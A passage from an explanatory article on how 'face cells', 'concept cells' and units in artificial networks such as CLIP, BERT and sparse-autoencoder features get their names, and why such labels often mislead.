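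The researchers then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them. People found it much harder to see a face, but the cells kept their preference. This preference came mainly from the quarters that contained the "eyes", which look like ordinary parts of objects when seen alone. Similarly, *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal the Selectivity of a Human Face Area* reports that face-like objects and faces with scrambled features could activate face-selective cells in people. A person who names a cell by looking at the pictures it responds to most may be describing their own perception more than the cell's tuning.

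Shi and colleagues found that the general account holds for only part of the response. They worked out the direction in which each cell's firing rose, separately for objects and for faces. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two directions were similar, and both pointed towards faces. Then, within 20 milliseconds, the direction for faces changed. In 62% of the cells in the middle patch, it clearly reversed along the dimensions that best separate faces from objects, so faces that had produced strong responses now produced weak ones. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. Their responses to objects showed none of these changes.

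The early response seems suited to detecting a face, and the later one to telling faces apart. Animal bodies without visible faces produced stronger average responses than some faces did, but they did not trigger the change. A later stage of processing that tracked the pattern of activity over time could therefore avoid the false alarms that would come from only counting impulses. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the psychologist Grace Lindsay says such findings are a reason to give up strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has one fixed response to each stimulus.

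None of these cells has to stand for one individual. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017) tested this by constructing faces that looked drastically different but produced identical responses in a single face cell. The researchers could still decode faces precisely from the activity of a population of cells.

### Film and free viewing

Outside the laboratory, faces move and turn away, and monkeys choose where to look. In a study published in 2015, David McMahon and colleagues recorded from cells in a face patch called AF while monkeys freely watched videos full of other animals. They followed the same cells over many sessions, so they could compare responses to repeated showings of the same video. Each cell responded consistently from one showing to the next, but cells in the patch often responded to different moments in the video. The two strongest shared patterns accounted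 for only 24% of the population's activity.

Close-ups of faces produced the strongest responses. Distant faces had little effect or even inhibited the cells, as did close-ups of monkeys' hindquarters. The hit rate for "face" therefore depends heavily on how near the face seems to be, which showing every face at the same size would not reveal. "Nearby face" might be a better short description of the patch, but it would still leave out a lot because the patch's cells are diverse.

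Khandhadia and colleagues (2021) showed monkeys videos of macaques calling. The sound altered the responses of most cells in the face patch AF, provided that a face was visible, but it affected very few cells in another patch, AM. An experimenter who used only silent photographs would have missed this difference and given cells in both patches the same name.

Face cells seem to keep their preference for faces when monkeys are free to move their eyes. A group at Harvard compared cells' preference for faces when a picture first appeared with their preference as the monkey then looked around it. The two were correlated at 0.63 across 6,312 recorded units. Of the 2,683 units that were face-selective, only 39 had significantly different preferences in the two conditions, though noise may have hidden some smaller differences.

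Where the viewer looks can also determine whether a cell responds. In *Fixations Gate Species-Specific Responses to Free Viewing of Faces*, Minxha, Mosher and colleagues (2017) recorded from the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, while people and macaques looked freely at arrays of pictures. The cells responded to a face only when the viewer looked directly at it. A cell's failure to respond to a face elsewhere in view would therefore count as a miss under the label "a face is present", but not under "I am looking at a face".

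### Stimulating face-selective sites

In 2006, Arash Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky tested whether activity at face-selective sites affects what monkeys report. They trained monkeys to say whether a noisy picture showed a face or something else, and passed a weak current through sites in IT cortex on some trials. Stimulating face-selective sites made the monkeys more likely to choose "face", and stimulating other sites did not. The effect was larger where the cells were more face-selective and where such cells formed a bigger cluster.

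The current reached many cells, as in the motion experiments in MT, so the result supports the label for the site rather than for each cell. The result also doesn't show what the monkeys saw. In a later experiment, researchers trained monkeys to report when they received stimulation, then searched for brief changes to a picture that the monkeys mistook for stimulation. When the stimulation site was a face patch, the monkeys mistook changes in which faces emerged for stimulation. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which stimulating face patches distorted the appearance of faces but not of other objects.

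The name "face cell" is better supported than "bug detector" or "edge detector" was. Faces excite many of these cells most, including in natural photographs, and electrical stimulation links the sites where the cells cluster to judgements about faces. But the name is often wrong about what made a cell fire, because bodies, round objects and eye-like parts can also drive these cells. It also leaves out the apparent distance of the face and the finer differences that affect the later part of the response.

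### The "Jennifer Aniston" cell

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips can record from single cells while the patient is awake. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Leila Reddy, Gabriel Kreiman, Christof Koch and Itzhak Fried used this method in 2005 to record 993 units in the medial temporal lobes of eight patients. Of these units, 343 were single cells and the rest were small clusters of cells whose impulses they could not separate.

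In the morning, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In the afternoon, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each subject whose picture had made a unit fire. Of the 132 units that responded to at least one picture, 51 responded similarly to different pictures of the same subject. For 38 of those 51 units, the subject was a particular person.

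One unit in the hippocampus, which is part of the medial temporal lobe, responded to seven pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. It responded very weakly or not at all to the other pictures in a set of 87, including pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Another unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of other women dressed as Catwoman. In the sessions that included written names, 8 of the 18 responsive units responded to the name as well as to the pictures.

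This test of invariance was stricter than those behind most neuron names in this field. The researchers chose the subject of the pictures in the morning and tested it with new pictures in the afternoon. The written name "Halle Berry" looks nothing like her photograph, so whatever the two share must come from what the patient knows.

The evidence that the units responded to nothing else is weaker. If each subject appears in about five pictures, a set of 87 covers only about 17 subjects. The researchers also counted a response only if it exceeded the unit's resting activity by five standard deviations. This is a sensible way to avoid false positives, but it excludes weaker responses that downstream cells might use.

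### What one response in a hundred means

Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch, examined the sampling problem in 2006. In a simple version of their argument, every cell in the region responds to exactly one of the 20,000 things a person knows. A set of 94 pictures would then have a 94 in 20,000 chance, or about 0.5%, of including any particular cell's subject. About five of the 993 recorded cells would be expected to respond to a picture, but more than a hundred units did. Even if each unseparated cluster held five cells, only about 17 responses would be expected.

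The researchers had found far too many responsive cells for each to have a single subject, unless they were extraordinarily lucky in their choice of pictures. If a cell responds to a share *a* of all the things a person knows, the chance that it responds to at least one of *n* random pictures is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Waydo and colleagues used the numbers of responsive cells and effective pictures in each session to calculate which values of *a* made those numbers likely. Their best estimate was about 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, this gives the group's figure of 50 to 150 things per cell.

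The table compares how such a cell, a more selective cell and a less selective cell would respond to 100 random pictures.

| Things the cell responds to, out of 20,000 | Chance of no response | Chance of exactly one | Chance of more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 108 (0.54%) | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| 400 (2%) | 13% | 27% | 60% |

Among cells that respond to 108 things and fire to at least one picture in the set, about three quarters will fire to only one picture. These will look like grandmother cells, although each also responds to about 107 things that the experimenter did not show. A cell that responds to only one thing would nearly always go unnoticed.

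The calculation treats cells as equally selective, which they probably are not. If every cell responded to 0.54% of subjects, about 40% of cells should respond to at least one picture in a set of this size, but only 13% of the units in the 2005 experiment did. The responsive units may each respond to many subjects, while others respond to very few or none. The estimate of *a* is also too high because the pictures were familiar, as the critics of the counting argument noted, and because cells that hardly ever fire are difficult to detect.

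Other researchers have found much broader responses. In 2015, André Valdez and colleagues reported on 432 well-isolated cells in the hippocampus and amygdala of people who viewed objects in a single session. The researchers used a single session because they thought the usual repeated showings might make cells more selective. On average, a cell's firing carried information about 26% of the objects, nearly 50 times Waydo's estimate. They used a different criterion for a response, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. But labeling a cell by a few very strong responses depends on deciding to ignore weaker ones.

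### Friends, films and stories

Wider tests soon found cells that responded to more than one subject. Quian Quiroga's group recorded at the Aniston site again the next day and found that the unit there also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. In later experiments, a cell that fired to Luke Skywalker also fired to Yoda, another *Star Wars* character. In 2016, Emanuela De Falco and colleagues tested whether such pairs reflected a general pattern. They measured association by patients' own ratings and by how often the names appeared together on the web, and found that pairs that activated the same cell were more closely associated than other pairs.

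New associations can form quickly. In 2015, Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried showed patients composite pictures of a familiar person in front of a landmark. Some cells that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark too, in some cases after a single showing. A label such as "Jennifer Aniston cell" could therefore become too narrow within a day.

Shared appearance may explain some responses better than shared meaning. Cao and colleagues (2025) contrast two accounts of how the brain represents faces. In exemplar-based coding, a cell responds to many different pictures of one person. Researchers have reported such "identity neurons" in the human amygdala and hippocampus. In feature-based coding, neural activity depends on facial features. Cao and colleagues found that some cells responded to several people with similar facial features, whether or not the patient knew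 them. It would be wrong to call these concept cells, even if their responses to the first few celebrities tested suggested that they were.

Film is closer to everyday experience than still images are, and patients can later recall it with nothing on the screen. In 2008, Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues showed patients short film clips and later asked them to recall the clips aloud. Some hippocampal and entorhinal cells that had fired to a clip fired again just before the patient mentioned it. The best-known example was a cell that preferred a clip from *The Simpsons*. Because the cell fired during recall as well as viewing, the result supports a label based on meaning. However, a clip contains characters, music, jokes and a setting, and the cell could have been responding to any of these.

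More recently, a team that included Florian Mormann and Jakob Macke recorded 2,286 cells in 29 patients while the patients watched all of *(500) Days of Summer*. A computer program used the combined activity of many cells to identify which main characters were on screen, so its success doesn't require a dedicated cell for each character.

Language offers a good test of whether "concept cell" is the right name. Doris Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported in 2024 that hippocampal cells selective for a person's name fired again when patients read a pronoun, such as "she", that referred to that person. Because "she" can refer to someone else in a different sentence, the word's appearance or sound could not explain the response.

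In 2025 Hernan Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues taught nine patients two stories about the same person or place. Nearly all the responsive cells fired in much the same way for both stories. The term "concept cell" implies this invariance, which contrasts with findings in rodents, where hippocampal cells often change their firing when the surroundings change. However, two short stories are a small sample of contexts.

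Marcel Bausch, Mormann and colleagues varied the context in another way, by asking patients different questions about the same pictures, such as which of two things was bigger. Their 2026 paper covers 3,109 cells in 16 patients. The firing of 597 cells depended on the picture and the firing of 200 depended on the question, with limited overlap between the two groups. Most cells that respond to a particular thing therefore seem not to encode the context, and remembering who did what would require both kinds of cell.

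### Concept cell or grandmother cell

The name "concept cell" describes the invariance of the best examples well. They respond to photographs, drawings, names, pronouns and memories of the same person, a range that no description of shapes could cover. The name is less suitable for cells tuned to facial features, and it misleads if it suggests that each cell responds to only one concept. A cell that responds to Aniston and Kudrow might stand for *Friends*, but nobody has shown that the 50 to 150 things each cell responds to, by Waydo's estimate, would have a theme in common.

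The estimate also implies that precision could be low. If a cell responded to 108 things and the patient came across all of them equally often, less than 1% of its responses would be to Jennifer Aniston. The figure could be much higher for a patient who watched *Friends* every evening. To measure it, researchers would have to record from the same cell for days of ordinary life and note what the patient saw, read, heard and thought about. This may never be fully possible.

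No one has confirmed a grandmother cell in the strict sense of a cell that responds to one familiar person and nothing else. So many cells respond that most of them are very unlikely to fit this definition. The cells also seem to do a different job from the one in Lettvin's story. They usually fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, well after face cells have begun to distinguish one face from another. People with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides can often still recognise people they knew before the damage, but have great difficulty forming new memories of them. If Portnoy lost these cells, he might therefore still recognise his mother but be unable to remember her latest visit.

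## Names for single units in artificial networks

A unit in an artificial network is a number that the network computes from its input, often in the same way as the weighted-sum model of a simple cell. Unlike physiologists, researchers who name these units can read every unit at once, test each one on millions of inputs and get exactly the same response whenever they repeat an input. If a name turns out to be wrong, the likely cause is therefore the choice of inputs or the way people interpreted the responses, rather than noise, short recordings or overlooked quiet cells.

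### Two routes to a name

One route is to synthesise an image that drives the unit hard, a procedure known as feature visualisation. It starts from random noise. A computer works out, for every pixel, how much a slight increase in brightness would raise or lower the unit's response. This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer then changes each pixel in proportion to its slope and repeats the process many times:

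new image = old image + step size × gradient.

The three-point cell with weights −1, 2, −1 gives a response of 0.1 to the image (0.2, 0.2, 0.1). The gradient is (−1, 2, −1), because light on the middle point adds twice its strength to the response and light on either side subtracts its own strength. One step of size 0.1 along the gradient changes the image to (0.1, 0.4, 0) and raises the response to 0.7. A second step gives the image (0, 0.6, −0.1), where a negative number means darker than grey, and a response of 1.3. If the researcher limits the total contrast, repeated steps lead to a copy of the weights, the pattern that researchers could not find using plain bars and gratings. For a unit deep in a network, the gradient changes with the image, and the steps can end at a peak that isn't the highest.

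Plain gradient ascent tends to produce noisy patterns. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes the usual remedies, such as slightly shifting and rotating the image during optimization. These make the final image easier to interpret, but they also build in assumptions about how it should look. The image is an artificial stimulus, like a bar or a cardboard worm, but a computer designed it to activate one particular unit.

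The other way to name a unit is to run a large collection of natural images or sentences through the network and look at the few that produce the strongest responses. These top-activating examples are natural, but they omit nearly all of the unit's responses. If a unit responds to 11% of 50,000 photographs, or 5,500, a name could fit the nine strongest examples while failing for most of the other 5,491.

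### The "cat neuron"

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether something like a grandmother cell could arise in a network trained on unlabeled images. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames. Then they searched it for units that responded to faces, human bodies and cats.

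The cat test set had 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. The researchers tried 20 thresholds for each unit and kept the best score. The best unit classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly, whereas answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%. Choosing the unit and its threshold on the same pictures used for scoring inflates the result, but probably not by much, since the best unit in an untrained network reached only 66%.

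The researchers did not report hit and false-alarm rates separately. If the unit's errors were evenly split between missed cats and false alarms, it would detect about 64% of the cats and respond to about 19% of the other pictures. Its precision would be 64% on the test set, but only about 3% on video in which one frame in 100 showed a cat's face.

The case for a learned preference is stronger, at least for the similar face unit, which scored 81.7%. The 48 test pictures that activated it most strongly were consistent with its name, and so was a synthesised image. When the researchers retrained the network without frames containing detectable faces, the best score fell to 72.5%, so the preference depended on having seen faces. "Cat neuron" is also a reasonable name for what the other unit prefers, but that unit was poor at detecting cats.

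### Curve detectors

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued that ten units in one of its layers detect curves, each at its own orientation, although nobody designed the network to do this. They were unusually explicit about what the claim required. Curves themselves had to cause the response, rather than something that often accompanies curves. The units also had to respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, have no important second meaning, and together cover every orientation.

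The researchers drew curves and varied their angle and radius, as physiologists had done with bars. The best drawings drove the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs. Angles made of two straight lines produced some response when one line ran in the right direction, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. This control shows that the units respond more strongly to a curve than to the straight pieces that approximate it. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

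For natural images, the team concentrated on one unit, which fired in about 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded. When the unit responded strongly, the image nearly always showed a curve. However, strong responses were very rare, and the unit seemed to fire weakly or not at all for most of the images Cammarata had labelled as curves.

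That would mean a low hit rate, but labelling errors make the rate hard to measure. If one image in 1,000 contains a clear curve, and the labeller wrongly sees curves in 1% of the rest, the wrongly labelled images will outnumber those with clear curves by about ten to one. The team therefore did not publish a graph of precision against hit rate.

Instead, they weighted each response by its strength. If a unit fires at 100 for 1% of images and at 5 for another 10%, the strong responses make up one in eleven responses but two thirds of the total output. By this measure, a weighted form of precision, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve unit's output.

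The team thought that many of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. To support this, they used feature visualisation to show which earlier units had contributed to each response. They may be right, but the evidence is not fully independent, because feature visualisation had also helped to name the unit.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later used InceptionV1's weights to work out how it detects curves, then built another artificial network that uses the same method. This gave the name "curve detector" support that "edge detector" lacked, because Hubel and Wiesel could only infer their wiring diagrams. Gorton (2024) re-examined InceptionV1's early layers with sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful combinations of units, and found that some units that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. A list of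 units with clear names can therefore leave out part of what a layer represents.

### CLIP's Spider-Man and Donald Trump units

OpenAI's network CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP's image-processing half that respond to one person or idea in several forms. A "Spider-Man" unit responds to photographs of the costumed hero, comic-book drawings, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". By comparison, a unit for people in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

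The researchers compared units in CLIP with human concept cells. Like concept cells, these units can respond to related subjects. For example, the unit for the series *Friends* also fires to Jennifer Aniston.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports a more thorough test of a Donald Trump unit, using about 650 labelled images that produced responses of different strengths. More than 90% of the images that produced responses beyond 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, a category that included slogans and hats as well as the man. The unit also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence.

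Goh and colleagues say that the weaker response helps to represent Pence, who has no unit of his own. Bowers's definition of a grandmother cell rules out such a role for weaker responses. Most other people whom CLIP recognises also have no dedicated unit and are represented by combinations of units. The researchers avoided "grandmother neuron" for this reason, and worried that "concept neuron" would lead people to read too much into the units. They preferred to think of the units as responding to topics.

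Other information may have no unit of its own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team could not find a San Francisco unit or neatly break the city down into units for things like "California" and "city".

A name can accurately describe what excites a unit and still be a poor guide to how the network uses it. A "finance" unit in CLIP responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". By making this unit fire, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. The unit's response to dollar signs fits its label, since they are arguably about finance, but later stages of the network mistakenly treat that response as evidence of a piggy bank.

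*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) gave more direct evidence about the use of such units. It found units that respond to particular image content inside language models trained only on text, and showed that altering these units can remove concepts from the models' captions. Like the experiments that stimulated motion cells in monkeys, altering a unit tests what effect its output has.

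### Why one unit can have several meanings

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also classifies a sample of 50 CLIP units by hand. The researchers judged 76% interpretable and 6% uninterpretable. The other 18% had several distinct meanings. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already described them.

One explanation is that a network has more things to represent than units. It can represent them all by using combinations of units, as in a population code. In this imaginary example, four units represent six things.

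| Thing in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | On | On | Off | Off |
| Car | On | Off | On | Off |
| Guitar | On | Off | Off | On |
| Bridge | Off | On | On | Off |
| Cake | Off | On | Off | On |
| Tent | Off | Off | On | On |

A later layer can recognise a cat because units 1 and 2 are on together. The code fails if a cat and a tent appear in the same picture, because all four units are then on, just as they would be for a car and a cake. But if most of these things rarely occur together, the confusion does little harm. Researchers call this kind of sharing superposition.

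Unit 1 responds to three unrelated things: cats, cars and guitars. If the three are equally common, the label "cat" has a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 33%. The top examples could easily hide this problem, because if cats activate the unit slightly more strongly than cars and guitars do, the nine strongest examples might all be cats.

Ordinary training doesn't force each meaning to correspond to one unit. A later layer receives weighted sums of many units, so it can use information in any mixture of them. Single units are convenient to measure, but they may not be the elements that carry meaning.

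A unit may respond to things that seem unrelated but share a feature. Many of the images that most excite InceptionV1's curve unit are of clocks, and someone who saw it respond to clocks and bowls might think it had two meanings, when it was responding to the curves in both. Deciding whether a unit has several meanings therefore depends partly on finding the right description.

### One BERT unit on three collections of text

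*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a unit's name can depend on the collection of sentences its examples come from. BERT is a language model from Google that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a unit and looked for the sentences that made it largest.

The Quora questions that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters were taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection suggested a clear name for the unit, but none of the names fitted the other two collections.

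The researchers then repeated the exercise with other units and four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random mixture of units | 33 | 82% |
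| Sentences chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

The top examples clearly had more in common than random sentences did. But random mixtures of units produced patterns as often as the units themselves, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a particular unit has a special meaning. On average, each unit produced 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so they lie close together in a space with 768 dimensions. The sentences furthest along any given direction are often near neighbours, so they resemble one another even if the direction doesn't correspond to any concept. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in each are about different things.

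Unusual sentences contributed to the illusion. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of the top examples in that collection. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 units. The illusion remained even when the researchers removed the outlying 10%, so outliers are not the main cause. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others.

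Some of BERT's units did keep a broad meaning across collections, although their ten top sentences would have been a poor way to find it, so the result doesn't show that the units are meaningless. The researchers counted how often particular words appeared as a unit's value rose. In a single collection, 23 to 30% of unit-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed the same trend in all four collections, but chance alone would almost never produce that many.

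*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that some units may not have the problem. It studied units that help a model predict a particular next word, using examples from at least two parts of a very diverse collection of text. Using more than one part was a sensible precaution, but the study covered only the units' strongest responses.

### Synthesised images compared with natural ones

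If a picture explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict what else will make the unit respond. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on InceptionV1. Participants studied a few images that strongly drove a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would also drive it. They chose correctly 82% of the time after studying synthesised images and 92% after studying natural ones (chance was 50%). With only one image to study, they scored 65% and 73%, respectively.

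Synthesised images are therefore informative, but less so than natural ones, even though designers had tuned the synthesis method on this network. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by choosing two new photographs, one among those that activated the unit most strongly and the other among those that activated it most weakly.

Zimmermann and his colleagues later extended the test to 767 units in nine networks. Natural examples gave scores of about 80% for every network. The more modern networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and some were harder. One reason to expect larger networks to be easier was that they have more units, so each unit might not need several meanings.

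Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two networks by using less extreme photographs. People's scores fell sharply, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more strongly than 99 in 100 others do. With synthesised images, scores fell almost to chance. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

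The units' responses tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so there was no sign that the strongest responses differed in kind from the rest. People had learned to recognise the extremes, which helped them much less with the rest of the range, though a harder test will always lower scores somewhat.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a possible reason why synthesised images are poor guides. They studied units in the last layer of InceptionV1, whose meanings are known because training assigns one category to each. If a synthesised "cat" resembles a cat to the network, it should excite much the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories. The synthesised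 images stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the network and became more similar to the photographs only in the last third. They activated the right unit in the last layer, but largely through different earlier units from those that photographs excite.

They also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that the synthesised images become unrelated to how its units respond to photographs, while its accuracy barely changes. This matters if an outside auditor relies on the images.

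Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general mathematical result. Suppose that a unit's response always lies between 0 and 1. Guessing 0.5 for every image will never be wrong by more than 0.5. They showed that knowing the images with the highest and lowest responses cannot guarantee a smaller maximum error, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. Another unit could have the same two extreme images but respond very differently to everything in between.

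This worst case applies to preferred stimuli in general, including those of nerve cells, though the participants' score of 82% shows that real units are more predictable. The researchers recommend using synthesised images to form ideas about a unit and other methods to confirm them.

### Recent tests of descriptions

Most of these checks depend on people looking at pictures, which is too slow for a whole network. Newer work scores written descriptions automatically, but the choice of score matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One score, overlap, is the number of images that both fit the label and excite the unit, divided by the number that do either.

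| Label | Precision | Hit rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

For a unit that responds to pets, checking labels against the top examples would not separate "pet" from the broader "animal", and testing them with newly generated images might not separate "pet" from the narrower "cat". Like "cat", a label that names only one meaning of a polysemantic unit is too narrow.

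Of 18 scores that the researchers examined, only five reliably fell both when a label became too narrow and when it became too broad, including overlap and the correlation between the label and the unit's response. Correlation stopped working well when half the test inputs were chosen because they drew the unit's strongest responses, a common shortcut that resembles a laboratory test in which half the stimuli are bugs. With this shortcut, correlation fell for only about 60% of the units whose labels had become too broad.

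*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a unit's description to predict its response to each part of an input, which tests weak responses as well as strong ones. The predictions closely match the real responses in its examples, which include a unit that fires at the first word of each sentence. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats naming as the reverse of ordinary machine learning, in which training looks for a network that fits labelled examples. Naming starts with a unit and looks for a label that fits its responses. This comparison allows formal guarantees about when to trust a description. It also suggests the old precaution of testing a name on examples that were not used to choose it.

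Descriptions of a unit usually focus on what excites it, but some inputs lower its response. Before the network sets negative totals to zero, the total for CLIP's Trump unit is strongly negative for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King, which its name doesn't suggest. *Letting the neural code speak* reports a similar problem in monkey V1, where what suppresses a nerve cell was harder to put into words than what activates it.

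Even recent tests don't always use natural input. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scores how interpretable single units are in four vision networks and three language models. It tested the vision networks on 50,000 photographs, but the language models on 100,000 common words, presented one at a time. An isolated word is an unnatural input for a language model, roughly as a bar on a blank screen is for a cat, so a high score doesn't show how a unit behaves when the model processes a paragraph.

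## Names for sparse autoencoder features in language models

If a unit responds to cats, cars and guitars, no short name will describe it well. Many researchers have therefore moved from naming single units to naming directions, called features, each of which is a mixture of all the units in a layer. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a larger model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts explains that the method assumes that a network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap, and that an autoencoder can separate them.

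### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. Call one such list h. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out the calculation. An encoder first works out how active each feature is:

z = σ(E h + a)

Each row of E is a set of weights, so a feature's activity is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, much as in the model of a simple cell. The function σ sets negative totals to zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds up the results to rebuild the original list:

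ĥ = D z + b

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty for activity in z).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second penalizes using many features at once, and α sets how strongly. A common penalty is the sum of the activities. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of features and set the rest to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, mostly kept the 64 most active of 16,384.

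Suppose h has only two numbers, one that tracks mathematics in general and one that tracks algebra, and an algebra text gives (3, 4). The autoencoder could use a mathematics feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 3 and a second feature with direction (0, 1) at strength 4, or it could use one combined feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5. Both options rebuild the list perfectly, but if α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and only 0.5 for the combined feature. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the mathematics feature does not activate on algebra. Researchers call this absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) use the same two subjects in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* to explain why a feature can miss cases that plainly belong to it.

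The method has roots in vision research. Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that representing images with only a few active elements at a time could account for the receptive fields of simple cells, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

### How a feature gets its label

An autoencoder produces a numbered list of unnamed features. To name one, researchers collect its top-activating passages, as they do for single units, and ask another language model what the passages have in common. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe single units in the much smaller GPT-2. The instructions are short; *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for example, asks for one general pattern in at most 30 words.

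Bills's group tested each description by having a language model use it to predict how strongly the unit would respond to each token, then correlating the predictions with the real responses. This takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now use a simpler test called detection, in which the language model reads the description and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In another test, called fuzzing, researchers mark some of the tokens in each text, and the language model judges whether the marks are in the right places.

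*Beyond Token Scale* gives the judging model eight texts, four that activate the feature and four that do not. A balanced test like this can hide that a feature responds to few of the texts that fit its label. Suppose a feature is active in 0.4% of texts, and its label fits 90% of those texts and 2% of the rest. The judge should sort 94% of a balanced test correctly. But in 100,000 ordinary texts, the label fits 360 of the 400 that activate the feature and 1,992 of those that don't. The feature therefore responds to only 15% of the texts that fit its label, although the balanced test would suggest 98%. With only four inactive texts, there is a 92% chance that the label fits none of them, so the test would usually not reveal the problem.

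Researchers choose half the texts from those that activate the feature, which inflates the hit rate, whereas the experimenter in the imaginary bug cell example inflated the precision by making half the stimuli bugs.

### A label that fits the 20 strongest texts

Precision suffers too if the texts come only from the top of the range. This imaginary feature is active in 1,000 texts.

| Feature's activity | Texts | Texts about lying | Share about lying |
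|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 to 8 | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 1 to 4 | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Below 1 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 158 | 16% |

A language model that reads the 20 texts with the strongest activity will label this feature "lying". The label fits all 20, but only 158 of the full 1,000. The other 842 might be about actors, surprise parties or people lying on sofas. Ignoring activity below 4 would raise the label's precision to 68%, but would exclude 90 of the 158 texts about lying. Whether this cutoff is fair depends on whether the weaker activity affects later layers.

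The table doesn't show the hit rate, because it leaves out texts about lying that didn't activate the feature. If there were 1,000 such texts, the hit rate would be about 14%. The table also doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. If someone turned the feature up, the model might tell more lies, write more about liars, or do neither.

### When the label doesn't fit the texts

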